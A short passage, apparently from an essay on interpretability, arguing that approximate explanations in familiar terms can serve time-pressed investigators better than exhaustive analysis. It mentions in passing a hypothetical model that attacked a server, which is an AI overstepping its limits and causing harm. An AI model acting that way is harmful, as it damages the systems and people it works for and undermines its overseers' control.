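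Someone therefore has to decide which concepts are worth a person's time. A grandmaster may be glad to spend a month on a few of AlphaZero's ideas, but an investigator with two days to find out why a model attacked a server may do better with an approximate account in familiar words, as long as it comes with a warning about what it leaves out. None of this favours analysing networks by hand, which takes far more expert time before anyone learns anything.
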